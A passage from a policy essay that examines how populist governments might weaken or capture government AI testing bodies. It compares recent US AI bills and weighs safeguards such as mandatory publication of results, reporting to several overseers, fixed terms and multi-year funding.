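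Testers need companies' consent, which gives the industry leverage over them under any government, since a body that publishes harsh results may lose access to the next model. Companies can also withdraw consent to protect themselves from a government that wants to use the tests against them. Yesilkagit and colleagues expect that under populists, some businesses will defend a regulator's autonomy because they want stable rules, and others will exploit a friendly government to capture the regulator. AI companies have reasons to do both.

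The speed of AI development weakens legal remedies. The EU's Court of Justice took more than two years to rule on the dismissal of Hungary's data protection commissioner, and a Brazilian judge suspended the head of the environmental agency more than two years after the mass dismissals at the agency. A company that releases a model every three months would release eight in two years. But expertise in this field goes out of date fast. A test that was hard for the models of 2024 may be too easy now, so losing the person who designed it does less harm than losing an experienced bank supervisor. A new government could also restart honest testing with the next model, without first repairing years of data.

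### Illustration: how turnover adds up

Suppose an AI testing body starts with three specialists in biological weapons. It normally loses 20% of its staff each year, but political pressure raises this by half, to 30%. These numbers are invented, although the size of the increase is roughly what Bellodi and colleagues found among managers under populist mayors in Italy.

| After four years | A fifth leave each year | Three-tenths leave each year |
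|---|---|---|
| Share of the original team still there | 41% | 24% |
| Chance that all three specialists have left | 21% | 44% |

The figures in the first row are 0.8 and 0.7, each raised to the fourth power. In a team of 50, the pressure causes only five extra departures in the first year, which few outsiders would notice. If a hiring freeze prevented any replacements, the team would shrink after four years to about 20 people in the normal case and 12 under pressure.

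The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. The people with the best offers will probably go first, so the team may lose skill faster than it loses people. If the agency can still hire, some recruits may come straight from AI companies and know the latest methods better than the people they replace. People in this field also often change jobs for reasons unrelated to politics, so the loss of three-quarters of a testing team in four years would not by itself show that the government had driven them out.

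### Populists on both sides of AI regulation

The definition of populism does not determine whether a populist will want more or less AI regulation. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that America is winning against China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) notes that AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown while the president wanted to go faster.

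Other politicians who set the people against an elite want much stricter rules. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator whom many scholars count as a populist, and Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term, spoke at the same conference that month. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They disagreed about China, because Sanders wants a treaty to pause advanced AI while Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology. Humans First, a conservative-led group, has since published an "America First AI Policy" that supports stronger safeguards (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

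Two bills show what such politicians would do with testing. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who often attacks large technology companies in populist terms, introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Senator Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, said the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". Under the bill, developers of the largest models would have to join government tests and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

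The bill is much weaker on expert autonomy. The energy secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would run the programme. The tests would be classified. Developers would receive the results, and Congress would receive yearly recommendations based on them. Outside experts would make independent assessments only "to the extent feasible", and these would be classified too. The secretary could not block a model that does badly, as long as its developer took part.

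The programme limits the secretary's discretion in one way, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and changing this definition would need Congress's approval. That makes it harder to use the programme against a disfavoured company, but the tests would miss any dangerous model trained with less computing power.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban "superintelligence", pause advanced AI development until new rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to enforce these measures. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. A board of experts would give the agency independent advice, but the agency would not have to follow it.

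The proposed ban covers systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say this already describes the best models on the market, so whoever ran the agency would decide whether products worth billions of dollars were legal. A populist president's appointee could apply the definition strictly to one company and leniently to another.

The table also includes the voluntary accord and the SAFE AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills on frontier AI now before Congress.

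| Proposal | What companies must do | Who has the last word | Where the experts sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's accord | Nothing by law, but they agree to outside audits | Mostly the companies | Auditing firms that the companies hire |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit to tests | Energy secretary | The secretary's department |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Get approval for advanced models and never build superintelligence | Head of the new agency | Its staff and an advisory board |
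| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards | Commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The three bills make very different demands on companies, but all of them put a political appointee in charge. How strictly a government regulates companies is a separate choice from how much autonomy it gives its experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has no power over any company and still publishes much of its research, while the energy secretary in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could compel companies to hand over their weights and would not have to publish anything. Populists are not alone in proposing political control, as mainstream politicians wrote the SAFE AI Act and co-wrote Hawley's bill.

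A populist government could therefore damage AI testing in two opposite ways. If it is friendly to AI companies, it may suppress findings that embarrass them. If it is hostile, it may give the testers more money and power and then tell them what to find. In the countries studied earlier, governments tended to capture agencies whose decisions they could use and to underfund agencies that mainly criticised them. If that pattern holds, an agency that only tests models risks being neglected and silenced, and giving it the power to block them would make it a more attractive target for capture.

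A government can restrict its testing agency while also intervening directly against AI companies. The Trump administration reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in the same month that it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

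### Which safeguards would help

Any AI bill in the US Congress must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Until 2029, safeguards that a commerce secretary might accept, or that Congress can attach to a spending bill, are therefore more realistic than a new independent regulator.

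The evidence is strongest for a duty to publish. Brazil's space institute kept reporting unfavorable deforestation figures under Jair Bolsonaro, and its maps and satellite images made the figures hard to falsify. ABC News compares AI testing to the work of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency answers to the transportation secretary, so it has little formal independence. But since 2007 the law has required crash ratings to appear on new cars' window stickers, so no secretary could quietly hide one manufacturer's bad result. The agency also buys its test cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturers' consent.

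An equivalent rule for AI could require testers to publish, soon after a model's release, what they tested it for, how many days they spent and how it did overall. They could leave out details that would help an attacker. Reporting the number of days would expose an honest but hurried test, which a loyal director might order. Officials could evade the rule by classifying everything, so someone outside the department would need to review each decision to withhold a result.

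Reporting to several overseers would make test results harder to suppress. Hanretty and Koop found that agencies were more independent in practice in countries where more political actors had to agree to a decision. Without a new law, CAISSI could send every result at the same time to the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the leaders of both parties on the relevant congressional committees. Hashim and colleagues note that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the president's party will no longer run those committees. Putting a board in charge of the testers is riskier. Board members from the opposition can publish a dissent, but a president can stop a board from working by leaving seats empty, as Mexico's president did until one institute could no longer meet. Testers should therefore be able to report without waiting for a board to vote.

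Outside evaluators helped in Argentina because there were several of them, some in the provinces and some abroad. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI developers have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December. However, an auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

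A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), makes the related objection that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asks Congress to make independent audits compulsory. Two of the three main bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would rely on independent verification organisations, while government staff would do the testing under SAFE. Private verifiers are harder for a president to purge than government staff, but whoever chooses them, whether the government or the companies, can favour friends. Having two groups test the same model separately would help more than perfecting either group, because outsiders would know something was wrong if the results differed widely.

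Foreign counterparts offer a similar benefit. Yesilkagit and colleagues cite research suggesting that international networks gave regulators more freedom from politicians at home, but the country cases showed little sign that networks restrained a determined government. In AI testing, the main advantage would be that a foreign agency also has the results. If British and American testers examine a model together, as they did in 2024, the US government cannot suppress the findings alone, though it could end the joint testing. Britain's access depends on American companies, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models. The EU's AI Office is a more dependable counterpart for models on sale in Europe because it can demand access by law.

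Research on West European regulators found that fixed terms help agency heads survive a change of government. Fixed terms also give governments more reason to appoint allies, and the best-protected agencies in those countries had the most party loyalists at the top. In Hungary, for example, the president of the competition authority received a new six-year term a month before the government that had chosen him lost power. Terms of three or four years, and appointments that require some opposition support, would reduce this problem.

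American law may not allow even that. Andrea Hsu of NPR reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not "saddle" the president with people he cannot work with. The possible exception for bodies that only measure is too uncertain to rely on. Britain and the EU could give the heads of their testing bodies fixed terms without this difficulty.

The evidence for protecting civil servants' careers is stronger in general than it is for AI testers. Income fell under populist American governors only where the civil service lacked protection, and tenure helped a Brazilian health official report an overpriced vaccine deal. A tester with a better-paid offer from an AI company needs this protection less, and it does not keep her from leaving. The right to attach her objections to a published result may help her more. Because the government can answer objections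 recorded openly, this right also avoids the main problem with secret resistance.

Multi-year funding is the hardest of these measures to judge, because none of the studies isolates its effect. It would let a testing body sign long contracts for computing power, give recruits some certainty, and remove the yearly budget threat that Poland's parliament used against the ombudsman. But secure funding does not protect a team by itself, since American science agencies kept most of their money in 2026 after losing many of their staff.

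### Would insulation deepen distrust?

Most of these safeguards would make it harder for elected politicians to control AI testers, and Gratton and Lee warn that such protection can provoke the purges it is meant to prevent. They also doubt that officials can be left to regulate themselves. Officials may even prefer to stay bad at detecting threats if that helps create a technocracy in which voters would lose too much by replacing them.

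The objection is serious for a regulator that can ban an AI model, but weaker for a body that only tests, because in the political model voters turn against officials who launch costly emergency policies, and testers do not launch policies. If CAISSI reports that an AI model gives substantial help to people who want to make a virus, an elected minister still decides whether to act. The protection should therefore cover the finding and leave the decision to politicians, who have to defend it to voters. The finding and the decision are never completely separate, because calling the help "substantial" is already a judgement about risk. Ministers or Congress could set that threshold openly before the testers see any results.

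Voters' distrust of AI testers also probably has a different source. Gratton and Lee assume that officials are keener than voters to act against a possible threat. But many voters seem to want action on AI, and a poll that Hashim and colleagues mention found that they want the next president to support a slowdown. They may suspect testers of being too close to the industry, particularly as many testers have worked for AI companies or hope to. Making the testers more skilled would not remove that suspicion. In Gratton and Lee's basic model, perfectly competent officials never disagree with voters, but a large enough bribe makes even them disagree.

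An agency protected from politicians therefore also needs protection from companies, such as a waiting period before a tester may join a developer whose model she has examined. The wait would put off some of the best recruits. Gratton and Lee's preferred remedy, recruiting officials from a wider range of backgrounds, is also difficult because so few people can do the technical work. It is easier to apply to the panels that set the thresholds, which could include hospital staff, network engineers and people whose jobs AI may replace.

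An expiry date can also keep a protected body answerable. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force the testers to show they had been useful. But a hostile majority could close the programme by doing nothing, which is easier than passing a law to abolish it.

Testing bodies may also have more supporters than most regulators. Yesilkagit and colleagues think regulators are vulnerable partly because few groups will defend them. Groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies signed the ARI letter, and ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. It is unclear how much these supporters would do in a real conflict. A company may want a testing body to be well funded but prefer that it keep its results private, and a campaigner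 who wants strict rules may not object if a minister dictates a harsh verdict.
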